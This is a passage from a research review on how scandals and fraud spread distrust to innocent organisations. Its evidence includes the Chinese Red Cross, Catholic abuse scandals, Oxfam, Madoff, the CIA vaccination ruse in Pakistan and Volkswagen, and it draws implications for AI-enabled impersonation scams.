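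Direct gifts to the needy rose by 88 million yuan while gifts to charities fell by 5.4 billion, so direct giving explains little of the drop, although Li suggested that much of the money had gone that way. SHINE's *Donations dive after charity scandal* quotes an official who said that total donations, including those to government, had stayed flat and only the recipients had changed. If so, more than five billion yuan must have moved to government bodies, but neither report includes a figure for that.

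The 86.6% figure is also a weak before-and-after measure. It compares one quarter with the previous quarter, not with the same months of 2010, so it doesn't account for seasonal changes in giving. Li's article appeared on 27 August, shortly before the second quarter ended. A second scandal broke the same week, involving a prominent philanthropist's 24-year-old daughter, who was supervising a project to build 1,000 schools in Africa.

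The full-year figures make a collapse of that size hard to believe. SHINE's *Red Cross donations decline* (2012) reports that public donations fell 18.1% in 2011 to 84.5 billion yuan, which implies a drop of about 18.7 billion. Donations for disaster relief alone fell by 20 billion, because the Yushu earthquake had raised giving in 2010 and there were fewer major disasters in 2011. Donations to all other causes combined therefore rose by about one billion yuan in the year of the scandal.

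The quarterly series must also leave out most giving. Its two quarters cover half the year but sum to 7.1 billion yuan, only 8% of the annual total. More than 60% of the year's donations, over 50 billion yuan, went through social organisations, a category that includes charities. Those organisations could have taken in more than 43 billion in the other six months, but it is far more plausible that the quarterly series covers only some of them or only some kinds of gift. Giving might still have grown faster without the scandal, which the annual total would not show. But the 86.6% describes a small and undefined part of Chinese giving, so it should not be used to represent the whole sector.

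### What the Red Cross itself lost

The Red Cross certainly received less money. The annual report put its 2011 receipts at 2.87 billion yuan, down 59.4%, which implies about 7.1 billion the year before. Its share of all public donations halved, from nearly 7% to 3.4%. Yet weeks before the year ended, China Daily's *Red Cross sees no dip in donations despite scandals* (2011) reported the society's own figure of nearly 4.2 billion yuan for the headquarters and all branches, and its claim that this was close to previous years' totals.

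The two accounts count different things, since one total is nearly 50% larger than the other, and neither explains the gap. They also compare 2011 with different years. The government makes the Red Cross the central collection point for donations after disasters, so its income soars in an earthquake year like 2010. Its secretary-general instead compared 2011 with the average of earlier years. The headquarters received nearly 600 million yuan in 2011, close to the roughly 630 million reported for 2007, before the great Sichuan earthquake. Even by the society's own total, 2011 was about 40% below 2010. Some of that decline would have happened without the Guo Meimei scandal, but nobody has worked out how much.

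Better evidence of lasting harm came in April 2013, when a magnitude 7.0 earthquake struck Sichuan and a lack of disasters could no longer explain low giving. Time's *Why Charity Shouldn't Begin at Home* (2013) reported that the Red Cross reached the area quickly but was badly short of donations. It also cited a survey in which almost three quarters of respondents said they would no longer give to the Chinese Red Cross. People often don't do what they tell pollsters they will do, but the shortage two years after the scandal is consistent with the survey.

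The evidence that distrust spread to other charities is weaker. Cheng writes that it did, citing the same quarterly figures. A children's leukaemia fund that had been receiving at least 100,000 yuan a month got only 7,000 in the first 19 days of August, a fall of roughly 90%. But the fund belonged to the Chinese Red Cross Foundation, so it carried the damaged name. Angelmom, another foundation, told Li that it was largely unaffected, perhaps because it lets donors give to a specific child's medical treatment. If Angelmom was right, donors were avoiding organisations that pooled donations without showing how they were used, more than charities in general.

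Fundraisers still report that scandals hurt charities that were not involved. The Diplomat's *2024 Was a Dismal Year for Chinese Philanthropy* (2025) quotes the head of Charity Box, a Shanghai organisation founded in 2020, as saying that scandals at state-backed charities made it difficult to raise money "even for non-governmental philanthropic organizations like us." She is well placed to know, but she also has a reason to blame others for a poor year.

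### Abuse scandals in the US Catholic Church

The strongest causal evidence on scandals and giving concerns sexual abuse by Catholic clergy in the United States. In *Losing my religion*, Bottan and Perez-Truglia (2015) compiled data on 3,024 local scandals between 1980 and 2010. They located each scandal at the parish where the accused priest worked or where the abuse allegedly happened, and dated it by the first news article about the accusation.

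They then ran an event study, which tracks an outcome in each place for years before and after its own scandal and compares it with places that had no scandal at that time. This removes the effects of fixed differences between places and of nationwide changes. The method fails if scandals tended to break where giving was already falling. That is unlikely because accusations typically surfaced decades after the abuse, and a 2002 Boston Globe investigation set off a large share of them at once. Giving in the affected zip codes also followed the same path as elsewhere in the two years before a scandal.

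From the fourth year onwards, a scandal lowered charitable giving in its zip code by 1.3%, plus or minus about 0.8 percentage points. This estimate is based on the charitable deductions listed on tax returns, which cover gifts to every kind of charity. Giving had not recovered more than ten years later. Catholic households made only about 23% of the listed donations in these areas, so if they alone cut back, their giving fell by nearly 6%. Separate data on individual households confirm that only Catholics gave less.

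The damage was local. The next table gives estimates from a version of the analysis that measures the affected zip code, its neighbours and the ring beyond them together.

| Long-term effect of one scandal | Same zip code | Adjacent zip codes | Next ring out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees of religious organisations | −2.6% | −1.2% | +0.1% |
| Charitable giving on tax returns | −1.2% | −0.2% | 0.0% |
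| Gifts to Catholic social-service charities | −11.5% | −0.8% | +1.0% |
| Employees of social-service organisations | −3.6% | −1.2% | +0.7% |

Outside the affected zip code, only the 1.2% fall in religious employees is statistically significant. The large fall in gifts to Catholic charities is also uncertain, because relatively few zip codes contain such a charity. When Bottan and Perez-Truglia estimated this fall without the neighbouring areas, it was 12.9% and only marginally significant.

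The method compares places, so it measures only the effect of local news about a local priest. If the Globe's reporting made Catholics everywhere give less, that drop would not show up in the comparison. The table therefore shows that a scandal in one parish had little effect on the next, but it does not rule out a general loss of confidence in the Church.

The estimates imply that the scandals together reduced Americans' giving by about $2.36 billion a year. Bottan and Perez-Truglia compare this with the roughly $3 billion that the Church had paid in lawsuits and related costs over forty years. The annual figure may be too high, because it uses the effect after nine or more years, about twice the average long-term effect, and assumes that people who do not list their donations on tax returns cut back as much as those who do.

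### Trust in other people

The Catholic study is also the only one of these that measured generalized trust, or trust in people in general. It used the answers that 4,695 people raised as Catholics gave to the standard trust question in the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. Four or more years after a scandal, their trust was 0.07 standard deviations higher, rather than lower as one would expect, but the difference was far from statistically significant.

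The estimated effect on trust is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval running from a fall of about 0.32 standard deviations to a rise of 0.46. The scandals reduced church attendance by 0.25 standard deviations, so the data are consistent with an equally large loss of trust. Bottan and Perez-Truglia say in their introduction that trust, among other beliefs, cannot have fallen as far as attendance did, but their estimates support this only for two related beliefs, that other people are fair and that helping others is important.

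The evidence on behaviour is firmer. Returning a census form is a small public service that brings the household no benefit, and the share of households returning theirs did not fall after a scandal. The estimate rules out a drop of more than about 0.2%. Voter turnout barely changed either. These are indirect signs of how people regard strangers, but they suggest that Catholics who lost faith in their parish did not withdraw from public life. Since betrayal by priests had no visible effect of that kind, it would be surprising if fake bank calls or charity appeals did, though the fakes may be far more frequent and they come from strangers.

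### Fewer people asking

Bottan and Perez-Truglia think giving probably fell because people who left their congregations were no longer asked to give, rather than because they distrusted charity. People who leave also stop seeing others give and learning about causes at church.

Two field experiments show how much being asked affects donations. When a charity left flyers on people's doors announcing its visit, adding a "do not disturb" box to tick cut donations by 30%. During a Salvation Army campaign, donations rose by 75% when fundraisers approached people directly. The scandals had almost no effect on belief in God, so a change of values seems an unlikely cause of the drop in giving.

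They also reject the idea that former Catholics simply avoided anything with the Catholic name on it, because gifts to Catholic charities fell in the first three years after a scandal while total giving did not. But that fall, of about 7%, is not statistically significant in their main estimates. This weakens their argument, and aversion to the name could still be part of the explanation.

If they are right about asking, the result applies to impersonation more directly than the rest of the scandal evidence does, because a donor who stops answering unknown callers and deletes unexpected appeals has in effect ticked the "do not disturb" box for every charity.

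### Where the departing money went

In *Substitution and Stigma*, Hungerman (2011) studied how the Catholic Church's abuse scandals affected other churches. Those churches gained members, whereas they would have lost them if the scandal had discredited religious institutions in general. Hungerman compared states with many accusations to states with few, before and after 2002, and estimated that the Catholic Church lost about two million members, or 3%. At first, people joining other faiths made up for this loss, but later a growing number reported no religion.

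Baptists gained the most, although they are among the most distant from Catholics in doctrine and style, while the Episcopal Church, whose worship closely resembles Catholic worship, gained almost nothing. Anger at the Catholic Church does not seem to explain this pattern, because former Catholics who said they had gradually drifted away ended up in much the same places as those who named the scandal. Similarly, the charity most like a distrusted organisation cannot count on gaining its donors.

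Hungerman's best-known number, $3 billion in extra donations to other faiths, is a rough extrapolation from the Southern Baptist Convention, the only denomination for which he had good financial records. Ten more accusations against Catholic clergy in a state were associated with 2.4% more in donations to Southern Baptist churches there, which adds up to about $675 million over roughly five years. Surveys suggested that Southern Baptists took in up to a fifth of the people who left the Catholic Church for another faith because of the scandal, and multiplying by five gives $3.38 billion. But the survey evidence covers only about 180 people, and if Southern Baptists took in a tenth, the same method would give nearly $7 billion. The published paper, *Substitution and Stigma* (Hungerman 2013), reports "about $3 billion."

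This sum is consistent with the loss of $2.36 billion a year. Tax returns record gifts to Baptist churches as well as Catholic ones, so Bottan and Perez-Truglia measured the net loss after any such shift. On a crude reading of the two studies together, other churches gained something like $0.7 billion a year while total giving fell by $2.4 billion a year, so gifts to other churches replaced perhaps a quarter of the money that Catholics stopped giving to their own.

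Timing helps to explain why the first study's results look worse than the second's. In the first three years after a scandal, about 70% of the decline in people calling themselves Catholic was offset by a rise in other religions. After that, only about a tenth was, because most of those who had tried another church left it too. Total giving did not fall significantly in the early years, but it fell afterwards and stayed lower. Hungerman's estimate covers roughly the first five years after 2002, when switching was most common. Charities that check their figures a few months after a scandal could therefore conclude too early that donors have simply moved to other charities.

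### Oxfam and regular giving in Britain

The British evidence comes from an early check of this kind. On 9 February 2018 The Times reported that staff of Oxfam, a large aid charity, had used prostitutes in Haiti. The scandal involved sexual misconduct, not fraud, and all the figures on it are before-and-after counts.

Oxfam's chief executive told Parliament that 7,000 people had cancelled their direct debits, the automatic monthly payments that many British donors use. The Behavioural Insights Team, a British research company, noted that this was less than 2% of the charity's direct-debit donors, which means Oxfam had more than 350,000 of them. Across the sector, 2.22% of direct debits were cancelled that February, and at that rate Oxfam would have lost nearly 8,000 donors in an ordinary month. The 7,000 cancellations came over a shorter period, so the number was probably above normal, but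 the scandal cannot have caused all of them.

Civil Society News (2018) reported what happened to other charities, using data that the Institute of Fundraising had collected from payment companies and fundraising agencies:

- The sector-wide cancellation rate of 2.22% was lower than the 2.78% of February 2017.
- Donations through JustGiving, an online platform, were 5% higher than a year earlier.
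- New sign-ups on the doorstep were level with the previous year, and rose in March.

The institute represents fundraisers, so it had an interest in calming its members and their donors, but its figures came from several independent companies and are consistent with each other. The figures' main weakness is that they cover only the first weeks.

Public confidence in charities changed more than donations did. Sight Magazine reported a survey of 1,000 people in which the share with a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in charities fell to 54%, from 60% the previous November. For overseas aid charities it fell from 40% to 36%, though a drop that small could be chance with samples of that size. Cancer charities kept the confidence of 76%. The research firm that ran the survey concluded that other causes were unharmed because people already saw aid charities as a separate group and trusted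 them less.

Regular donors may be especially likely to keep giving even when a charity disappoints them, because cancelling a direct debit takes more effort than letting it continue. Donors who receive an unexpected appeal must decide whether to give each time. The Oxfam figures are therefore most reassuring for charities that rely on monthly gifts, and less informative about those that depend on one-off donations after a disaster.

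Give.org, a charity monitor, surveyed donors about harassment in American charities. Of those who had cut or stopped their gifts over a harassment case, more than 47% said they gave instead to a charity with a similar mission, and just over 13% gave to a different cause. Roughly two fifths reported neither. These are recollections from donors who had already cut or stopped their gifts, so they cannot show how common that reaction is. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Donor Anger at Sexual Harassment Hurts Charities Even Where Abuse Didn't Happen*, one of the survey report's authors thought the harm reached the cause and then the whole sector.

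### Fraud that charities disclosed

Fraud inside a charity is closer to impersonation, because the charity is often the victim. American nonprofits report on Form 990, their annual tax return, whether they have suffered a "diversion of assets," which includes theft and embezzlement. Ford (2013) discusses a Washington Post investigation of more than a million such forms over four years, in which about 1,000 nonprofits had reported a diversion. She objected that the coverage made victims sound like culprits, a mistake that a donor skimming the headline could easily make too.

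Ford also mentions a list of the 50 worst charities in America. Most were apparently set up to enrich professional fundraisers, under names similar to those of well-known legitimate charities. This kind of impersonation relied on paperwork and is older and slower than AI-enabled fraud.

Harris, Petrovits and Yetman (2024), in *Spreading the News*, tracked donations to nonprofits that disclosed a diversion of assets. Donations fell afterwards, and fell further when the press reported the case. Donors reacted more strongly to larger losses and vague explanations, but only in cases that received coverage. Charities that recovered more of the money and improved their governance saw smaller drops in donations. The study is observational, and a charity careless enough to suffer a theft may have been losing donors for other reasons, so the link with news coverage is more convincing than the fall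 alone.

*The Impact of Sanctioning in the Nonprofit Sector* (Mayo, 2024) uses a design closer to that of the Catholic study. Charity Navigator, the most widely used American charity-rating website, has posted warnings about reported misconduct since 2014. The paper compares 177 charities that received a warning with charities that had not yet received one and charities that never did. Donations did not change on average, but they fell by 30% where media coverage of the case increased.

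That average has two limitations. Charity Navigator takes its information from public reporting, so attentive donors may have reacted to the news before the warning appeared. The warnings also mix fraud with other kinds of misconduct, and only a third concerned financial wrongdoing by individuals against the charity itself.

Together, the two studies suggest that the donations a charity loses after a fraud depend mostly on publicity. This implies that a thousand fake appeals with no press coverage could harm the reputation of the charity they impersonate less than a single one that makes the national news. The unpublicized appeals would still defraud donors and divert money meant for the charity.

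The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Donors Want Board Action, Not a Lawsuit, When Fraud Occurs* describes an experiment in which participants imagined having given $250 to a nonprofit whose finance chief then stole from it. Prosecuting the thief did not persuade them to keep giving as much as before. Firing a chief executive who had known nothing about the theft made them want to give less than if the charity had done nothing. Reorganising the board, with financial experts and regular reviews, helped. Donors apparently cared more about evidence that the theft could not happen again than about punishment. A charity that criminals have impersonated has a harder time providing that evidence, because the weakness lies outside the charity.

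### When a similar charity gets into trouble

None of these fraud studies measured what happened to other charities, and Mayo lists such spillovers as a question for future work. The available evidence is two anecdotes and an indirect test. In 1992 the head of United Way, a federation of local charities, retired after allegations of fraud and mismanagement. Bottan and Perez-Truglia mention a common belief that this reduced donations to its local affiliates, which shared its name. The second case involves charities linked only by similar work. After journalists questioned the bestselling book "Three Cups of Tea" and its author's handling of money at his charity, the Central Asia Institute, other international development charities reportedly found it harder to raise money.

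Grant and Potoski (2013), in *Collective Reputations Affect Donations to Charities*, use ordinary changes in charity ratings to test whether charities' collective reputations affect donations. Charity Navigator rates charities from zero to four stars, which at the time depended on financial measures such as overhead costs and debt. At the bottom of each charity's page, it lists similar organisations with their stars. Grant and Potoski used data on 3,120 charities from 1993 to 2008, sorted them into 346 groups by state and field of work, and calculated what the ratings would have been in years when Charity Navigator published none.

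When the average rating of a charity's peers rose or fell by one star, its own donations rose or fell by about 3.6%. This held only where Charity Navigator had published the ratings, not where the researchers had calculated ratings that donors could not see. They concluded that Charity Navigator had created the shared reputation by showing donors which charities belonged together.

The 3.6% change in donations corresponds to a one-star change in the average rating of a charity's peers, so a single peer's fall usually has a smaller effect. The groups contain about nine charities each on average. If one of a charity's eight peers fell from four stars to zero, the average would drop by half a star and the charity would lose about 1.8% of its donations. If that peer lost only one star, the loss would be under half a percent. Mayo (2023) found in *Navigating the Notches* that a charity's own rise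 from three stars to four increases its donations by about 6%. However, a lost star usually reflects something like high administrative costs. A fraud in the headlines would be much worse news, so a real scandal could have a larger effect on similar charities.

The figure may not reflect a loss of trust at all. *Collective Reputations Affect Donations to Nonprofits* (Grant and Potoski, 2015), the published version of the work with 3,413 charities, attributes the effect to the charities, which appear to have changed their fundraising in response to the ratings, and donations followed. Donors may not have transferred any trust or distrust from one charity to another.

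Even the direction of the effect is in doubt. *The Effect of Peer Ratings on Nonprofit Contributions* (Pela, 2024), a master's thesis, examines 448 charities in 117 groups between 2000 and 2010. It uses the fixed cutoffs at which Charity Navigator converts numerical scores into stars, because charities just above and just below a cutoff are almost identical but get different ratings. When a peer crossed the line to three or four stars, a charity's own donations tended to be lower, as one would expect if donors use ratings to choose between rivals. Pela doubts that the result is causal, because a key condition for the method may not hold. But if donors do behave that way, a charity could gain from a competitor's disgrace, and the 3.6% would have the wrong sign as an estimate of how a fraud at one charity affects donations to others.

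## How distrust spreads from one organisation to others

Donation records show that a scandal at one charity sometimes costs similar charities money and sometimes sends them new donors, but seldom show why. Experiments can distinguish between the possible reasons because researchers control who betrays whom and what the next organisation has in common with the betrayer. Which organisations people come to distrust depends on the reason. People may distrust an innocent organisation because it belongs to the same category as the guilty one, because they expected better and feel let down, because they now think cheating is more common than they had believed, or because friends and neighbours have told them about their losses.

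### A shared label

In *Once bitten, twice shy*, Chou, Hsu and Myung (2022) ran six experiments on people who had recently seen a betrayal of trust. Participants became less willing to trust somebody new, but only if the newcomer shared a group label with the betrayer. Some experiments used economic games in which one player entrusts money to another. In others, participants either made real donations to charities or estimated how likely a charity was to have a future scandal.

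*Once Bitten, Twice Shy* (Hsu, Chou and Myung, 2021), an earlier version with three studies, reports that distrust can spread even when the link between two people is weak. Participants who were betrayed at the start of a game trusted a different partner less, even though that partner and the betrayer shared only the name of their group. One person's behaviour is very weak evidence about another who merely has the same label.

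The 2021 version also tested whether distrust spread because the betrayal violated participants' expectations or because it shook their belief that people get what they deserve. The 2022 paper attributes the spillover to violated expectations. If that is right, distrust would spread most from the organisations of which people expect the most, which are also the ones scammers prefer to impersonate.

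In these experiments the betrayer belonged to the group, but a scammer posing as a bank is not a bank. A customer who understands this may group him with scammers or unexpected callers instead, while one who doesn't will group him with banks. The experiments suggest that distrust will spread to whichever group the customer chooses, but they don't show which one people choose after an impersonation.

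### What one betrayal teaches about the rest

Labels matter partly because people use one member of a group to estimate what the others are like. Suppose an investor's opinion of financial advisers is worth n past dealings, in which a share q of the advisers cheated. If the next adviser cheats her, her estimate of that share rises to

(nq + 1) / (n + 1)

and if he is honest, it falls to nq / (n + 1). With q = 1% and n = 1,000, one cheat moves her estimate from 1% to only 1.1%. With n = 100 the estimate rises to about 2%, and with n = 10 it rises to 10%. A single bad case therefore teaches most to people who know least about that kind of organisation, and a long record of honest dealings protects everyone in the category.

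Bad news also changes the estimate more than good news does. A cheat raises it by (1 − q)/(n + 1), while an honest dealing lowers it by q/(n + 1). When q is 1%, it takes 99 honest dealings to offset one cheat.

People do react more strongly to bad experiences, though by a smaller margin. McCombs School of Business' *For Consumers, Distrust Outweighs Trust* describes 21 studies by Annabelle Roberts, Emma Levine and Jane Risen, with nearly 12,000 participants. In ten of them, participants exchanged money online with one partner and then decided whether to trust another. In the other eleven, they read about everyday situations, such as lending something to a neighbour, learned whether the person had proved trustworthy, and rated how much they would trust someone else in a similar situation. A betrayal lowered trust in the next person about twice as much as a good experience raised it. This imbalance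 need not be irrational, since the formula gives the same two-to-one ratio if people start out expecting a third of their partners to cheat, a plausible guess in a game for money between strangers.

But learning cannot be the whole explanation. Participants who played against algorithms did not become less trusting, even when the algorithm kept all their money, although someone who was only estimating odds would have learned from that too. Roberts thinks that people also want to avoid repeating an unpleasant feeling, and that they don't see dealings with software as social. AI scams will probably still reduce victims' trust, because victims think the caller is a person and, once they discover the fraud, know that a criminal was behind it.

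An experiment by Chang, Abascal and Baldassarri (2026), in *Trust over repeated interactions*, found much less spillover. White American adults received 10 tokens, together worth 50 cents, and could send none, five or all of them to a partner. The researchers quadrupled whatever a participant sent. The partner, a computer program presented as either White or Latino, kept everything or returned a little over half. Participants then played again with a different partner.

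Participants cheated by a Latino partner were less likely to pick another Latino partner for the second round than those whose Latino partner had been fair. Cheating by a White partner did not change what participants did next. When the researchers assigned the second partner, participants who had been cheated sent as much on average as they would have otherwise. Only those who had first sent half their tokens, a sign that they were unsure, sent less after being cheated.

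This pattern fits the formula, because White Americans have on average dealt with many more White strangers than Latino ones, so they learn little from one more White cheat. The experiment had twelve versions with about a hundred people in each, so it could have missed a modest spillover. The experiment also suggests that distrust may first affect whom people choose to deal with. Donors can easily switch charities or stop giving, but taxpayers must keep dealing with the tax office.

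### Madoff and the advisers who had nothing to do with him

Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of the NASDAQ stock exchange, ran an investment firm that paid existing investors with new investors' money. This Ponzi scheme collapsed in December 2008. In *Trust Busting*, Gurun, Stoffman and Yonker (2018) measured how the fraud affected other investment advisers.

They took the names and addresses of Madoff's clients from a list released by the bankruptcy court, which gave them 10,276 distinct names. They combined these with the yearly reports that investment advisers file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, and with deposits at bank branches. They dropped every adviser alleged to have invested with Madoff, which left 3,951. If distrust had spread, advisers with clients near many victims should have lost more after 2008 than advisers with clients near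 few. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of fixed differences between the two groups, as the event study of Catholic parishes also did.

The obvious danger is that Madoff did not choose his victims at random. Many were older, wealthy and Jewish, and he was exposed in the middle of a financial crisis, to which such communities might have responded differently anyway. Gurun and colleagues dealt with this in several ways:

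- They compared advisers within the same state or county in the same year.
- They repeated the analysis on advisers matched by local age, income, wealth and religious make-up, and found slightly larger effects.
- They checked that both groups had grown at similar rates before the fraud came to light.
- They tested earlier years, including the crash of technology shares after 2000, and found no comparable loss.

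Some unmeasured difference that mattered only in 2008 could still explain the result, but it would have to be a peculiar one.

Advisers with an average of at least one victim per office zip code lost about 6.7% of their assets relative to other advisers. When Gurun and colleagues measured exposure by where an adviser's clients lived, one standard deviation more victims per head lowered assets by 4.9%. Bank deposits rose by about 4% more in zip codes with victims than in those without. Each standard deviation of exposure also raised an adviser's chance of going out of business by 1.2 percentage points, a large increase on the normal closure rate of 2.7% over the two years.

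The effect varied widely by type of adviser. The percentages in the next table are calculated from their regression estimates for a simpler version of the model, which gives an effect of 5.7% for all advisers together.

| Type of adviser | Assets lost per standard deviation of clients' exposure |
|---|---|
| Managers of private funds, like Madoff | 8.4% |
| Other managers, mostly serving individuals | 2.7% |
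| No financial planning offered | 6.1% |
| Financial planning offered | 1.4% |

The last two rows are for advisers who did not hold their clients' money. The advisers who lost the most were those most like Madoff's firm, which advised pooled funds and offered no financial planning. Planning involves regular conversations about a client's retirement, children and debts, which Gurun and colleagues argue build trust. Advisers who offered it lost less than a quarter as much as those who didn't, even though planning doesn't stop an adviser from stealing.

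Custody makes theft easy because the adviser holds the client's cash or securities, as Madoff did. Advisers with custody seem to have lost more than others, but the estimate is too imprecise to be sure. Gurun and colleagues suggest that clients may not have understood why custody matters. An innocent organisation may therefore gain more from knowing its customers than from a safeguard they don't understand.

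The withdrawals were largest in states that had both many victims and a large Jewish population. The increase in bank deposits also shrank with distance from victims. It was over 5% in a victim's own zip code, almost 3% within ten miles, and close to zero beyond that. Local newspapers and television cover wider areas, so Gurun and colleagues conclude that distrust spread mainly through people who knew victims or belonged to the same community. But the Madoff fraud was national news, and the method cannot detect distrust that rose equally everywhere, so the ten-mile limit applies only to the additional distrust near victims.

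Research on another scandal gives less support to the idea that distrust spreads through talk among acquaintances. Dupont (2021), in *The Role of Trust in Financial Decisions*, found that Catholic households became 3.3% to 5.9% less likely to own shares after news that their local bishop had mishandled abuse by priests. The fall was about the same among regular churchgoers as among people who seldom attended, although the regulars would have heard more about the scandal from other Catholics. The fall was larger in counties with many Catholics, and Dupont attributes it to local social norms. Because the stock market shares no label with the Church, the study implies that distrust can sometimes spread further than the betrayal experiments suggest.

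### The reported $363 billion

Gurun and colleagues multiplied each adviser's starting assets by its clients' exposure and by the estimated effect. The results added up to $363 billion, about twenty times the $17 billion that a court ordered in restitution for the fraud itself. Other versions of the model gave totals between $318 billion and $430 billion.

The $363 billion total is much less certain than the percentages. The regression counts every adviser equally, but the total depends mainly on the largest firms, since the average adviser managed $1.8 billion and the median only $226 million. If clients of the biggest firms reacted less than clients of small ones, the total is too high. It would be too low if trust also fell equally across the country, because the calculation leaves out any such loss. The same kind of calculation for bank deposits gives an increase of about $97 billion,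 or 27% of the withdrawals. Gurun and colleagues could not trace the rest, so two separate sets of records support only the $97 billion.

The money moved from advisers, whom clients had to trust, to banks, where they hardly needed to trust anyone because the US government insures deposits up to a limit. Investors also had reason to doubt even advisers who did not resemble Madoff. His firm was registered with the SEC, which received warnings about him from 2000 onwards and did not act, so investors learned that the official check on every adviser could fail badly. Confidence in the criminal justice system also fell more in the areas most affected, but only among people with a college education or higher incomes.

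AI impersonation can similarly undermine a safeguard that organisations share. A customer who finds out that a call perfectly imitating her bank's voice and number was fake learns that a familiar voice and number don't prove who is calling. This is equally true of calls from other banks, so it is reasonable for her to trust messages from the whole industry less.

### A vaccination campaign as a disguise

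In Pakistan, the CIA used a trusted service as a disguise, as scammers do. In March 2011 Shakil Afridi, a Pakistani doctor working for the agency, began giving hepatitis B vaccinations in Abbottabad. The CIA wanted DNA from children in a compound where it suspected Osama bin Laden was hiding. Neither the health workers Afridi hired nor Pakistan's health authorities knew this. As far as anyone knows, the vaccines were genuine. American forces killed bin Laden in May, and The Guardian revealed the ruse on 11 July.

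The comparison is imperfect because a real doctor had used a real vaccination campaign for spying, which gave parents better grounds for distrust than most impersonation scams do.

The Pakistani Taliban had attacked vaccination for years, claiming among other things that it was a plot to sterilise Muslims. Now they could point to a proven case of deceit. They accused health workers of being spies and issued religious edicts against vaccination, one of which, in June 2012, named Afridi.

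*In Vaccines We Trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2021) examines the vaccination records of 18,795 children in 115 districts, born between January 2010 and July 2012 and no more than two years old when interviewers visited. Because parents' memories are unreliable, the study counts a child as vaccinated only if the interviewer saw the dose recorded on a vaccination card. It covers the polio, measles and DPT (diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus) vaccines, none of which had been part of the CIA's campaign.

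The study compared children by both date of birth and district. Children born after July 2011 were born after The Guardian's report. Most children who receive the polio or DPT vaccine get a first dose within three months of birth, so parents of children born before the spring of 2011 had usually decided whether to vaccinate before the report came out. Children get the measles vaccine at about nine months, so for measles the earlier group was children born before July 2010. The main comparison left out children born in between.

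In 2008, a coalition of Islamist parties with close ties to the Taliban won only 3% of the vote nationally but more than 20% in some districts. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann used its vote share to measure support in each district, and assumed that parents in districts with more support would hear more of the Taliban's propaganda and believe more of it.

In the published version, Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (2022) report that vaccination fell by 23% to 39% in districts at the 90th percentile of support for Islamist parties, relative to districts at the 10th. These figures compare districts and do not measure the fall across Pakistan as a whole. In the quarter of districts with the lowest support, the share of children vaccinated at each age was about the same before and after the revelation.

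For each standard deviation increase in Islamist support, the probability of a first dose fell by 5.8 percentage points for polio and 5.4 for DPT and measles, or 12% to 20% of the average rates. The two economists' summary for the Cato Institute gave a range of 9% to 13%, which would make the gap between the two kinds of district about 17% to 25%. The lower figures probably come from an earlier draft, but the difference shows how much the result depends on the choice of model.

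### The ruse and the propaganda

The estimate combines the effects of the news of the ruse and the campaign that exploited it. Several findings suggest that the news alone did little. Vaccination fell most where people relied on religious leaders or word of mouth rather than following and trusting mainstream media. Mainstream media covered the ruse well, so if the facts had put parents off, vaccination should have fallen most where people followed and trusted those media. The survey of media habits dates from 2013, so the habits may have changed in response to the events, and Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann call the evidence suggestive.

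The fall in polio and DPT vaccination was also about three percentage points larger for girls than for boys. A rumour that vaccines sterilise girls gives parents a reason to treat daughters differently from sons, which news of a spying doctor does not.

Propaganda alone had not had the same effect, however. The Taliban's claims had circulated for years, yet among children born before the critical period, vaccination was not falling in the strongly Islamist districts relative to the others. The ruse seems to have made these claims believable to people already inclined to listen. This implies that scammers who imitate an institution could do less harm to trust in it than someone who uses their frauds to support an accusation. A politician or influencer who already calls banks or charities corrupt could present a wave of convincing fakes as confirmation.

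The study also examines whether vaccinators stopped coming. Administrative records show no relative change in the number or reach of polio vaccination drives in the strongly Islamist districts. The Taliban's campaign of killing health workers began in July 2012, when the last children in the main sample were being born.

Distrust also spread to other kinds of medicine. When children fell ill, parents in strongly Islamist districts became less likely to take them to a formal doctor and more likely to turn to spiritualists, homeopaths or chemists. The probability that a traditional birth attendant had helped deliver the youngest child rose by 3.8 percentage points, or 11%, for each standard deviation of Islamist support. Polio cases rose by about 0.8 per district, nearly doubling the average. But the polio figures cover only 2009, 2010, 2011 and 2014, and by 2014 vaccinators had been under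 attack for two years, so distrust cannot explain all of the increase.

The gap between districts began to narrow for children born after mid-2012. Vaccinators had started carrying religious books and phone videos that described vaccines as safe and compatible with Islam, and health officials had enlisted local religious leaders. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann offer this as one possible explanation for the recovery. If they are right, reassurance helped because it came from people doubtful parents already trusted. Children born around the time of the revelation still had lower vaccination rates, because parents who had refused the early doses seldom went back for them.

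### Volkswagen and other German cars

Shared reputations exist in ordinary product markets too. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software to cheat emissions tests. Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues estimated in an earlier version of *Firms and Collective Reputation* that the scandal reduced the US sales of BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart by about 105,000 vehicles, worth $5.2 billion.

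That total combines three changes in what people bought. Damage to the reputation of German cars accounted for most of the fall, and a move away from diesel added to it. Some buyers who left Volkswagen chose another German make, which offset part of the loss. In the published paper, Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues (2023) estimate that the reputational spillover lowered the value buyers placed on the other German cars by an average of $2,057 and reduced their annual US sales by 34.6%. These figures rest on a model of what people would have bought without the scandal, so they are less certain than a count of lost customers would be.

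Messages on Twitter give some independent support. Insurance Journal (2019) reports that negative sentiment towards Volkswagen went from 3 percentage points below the company's average to 26 points above it. Sentiment towards the other German makers worsened by 3.5 points, about an eighth as much. The label "German engineering" had long helped to sell all these cars, and it now worked against them, even though few customers can have thought that BMW had written Volkswagen's software. Dimitrije Ruzic, one of the study's economists, advises in INSEAD Knowledge that the longer a firm has shared a reputation, the more it needs a plan for when that reputation fails.

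A buyer could reasonably have doubted the other German makers. Firms in the same industry and country may use similar technology and face the same lax regulator, so cheating by one is some evidence that the others cheat too.

### When distrust spreads, stays put or helps rivals

When an organisation is disgraced, a rival gains if it meets the same need and falls outside the category that people blame. Investors who blamed advisers turned to insured banks, and Americans who left the Catholic Church joined Baptist congregations much more often than Episcopal ones. After the Volkswagen scandal, BMW seems to have lost more from being a fellow German firm than it gained from being a competitor. A rival like BMW can therefore gain or lose depending on whether customers blame Volkswagen, German firms or the car industry.

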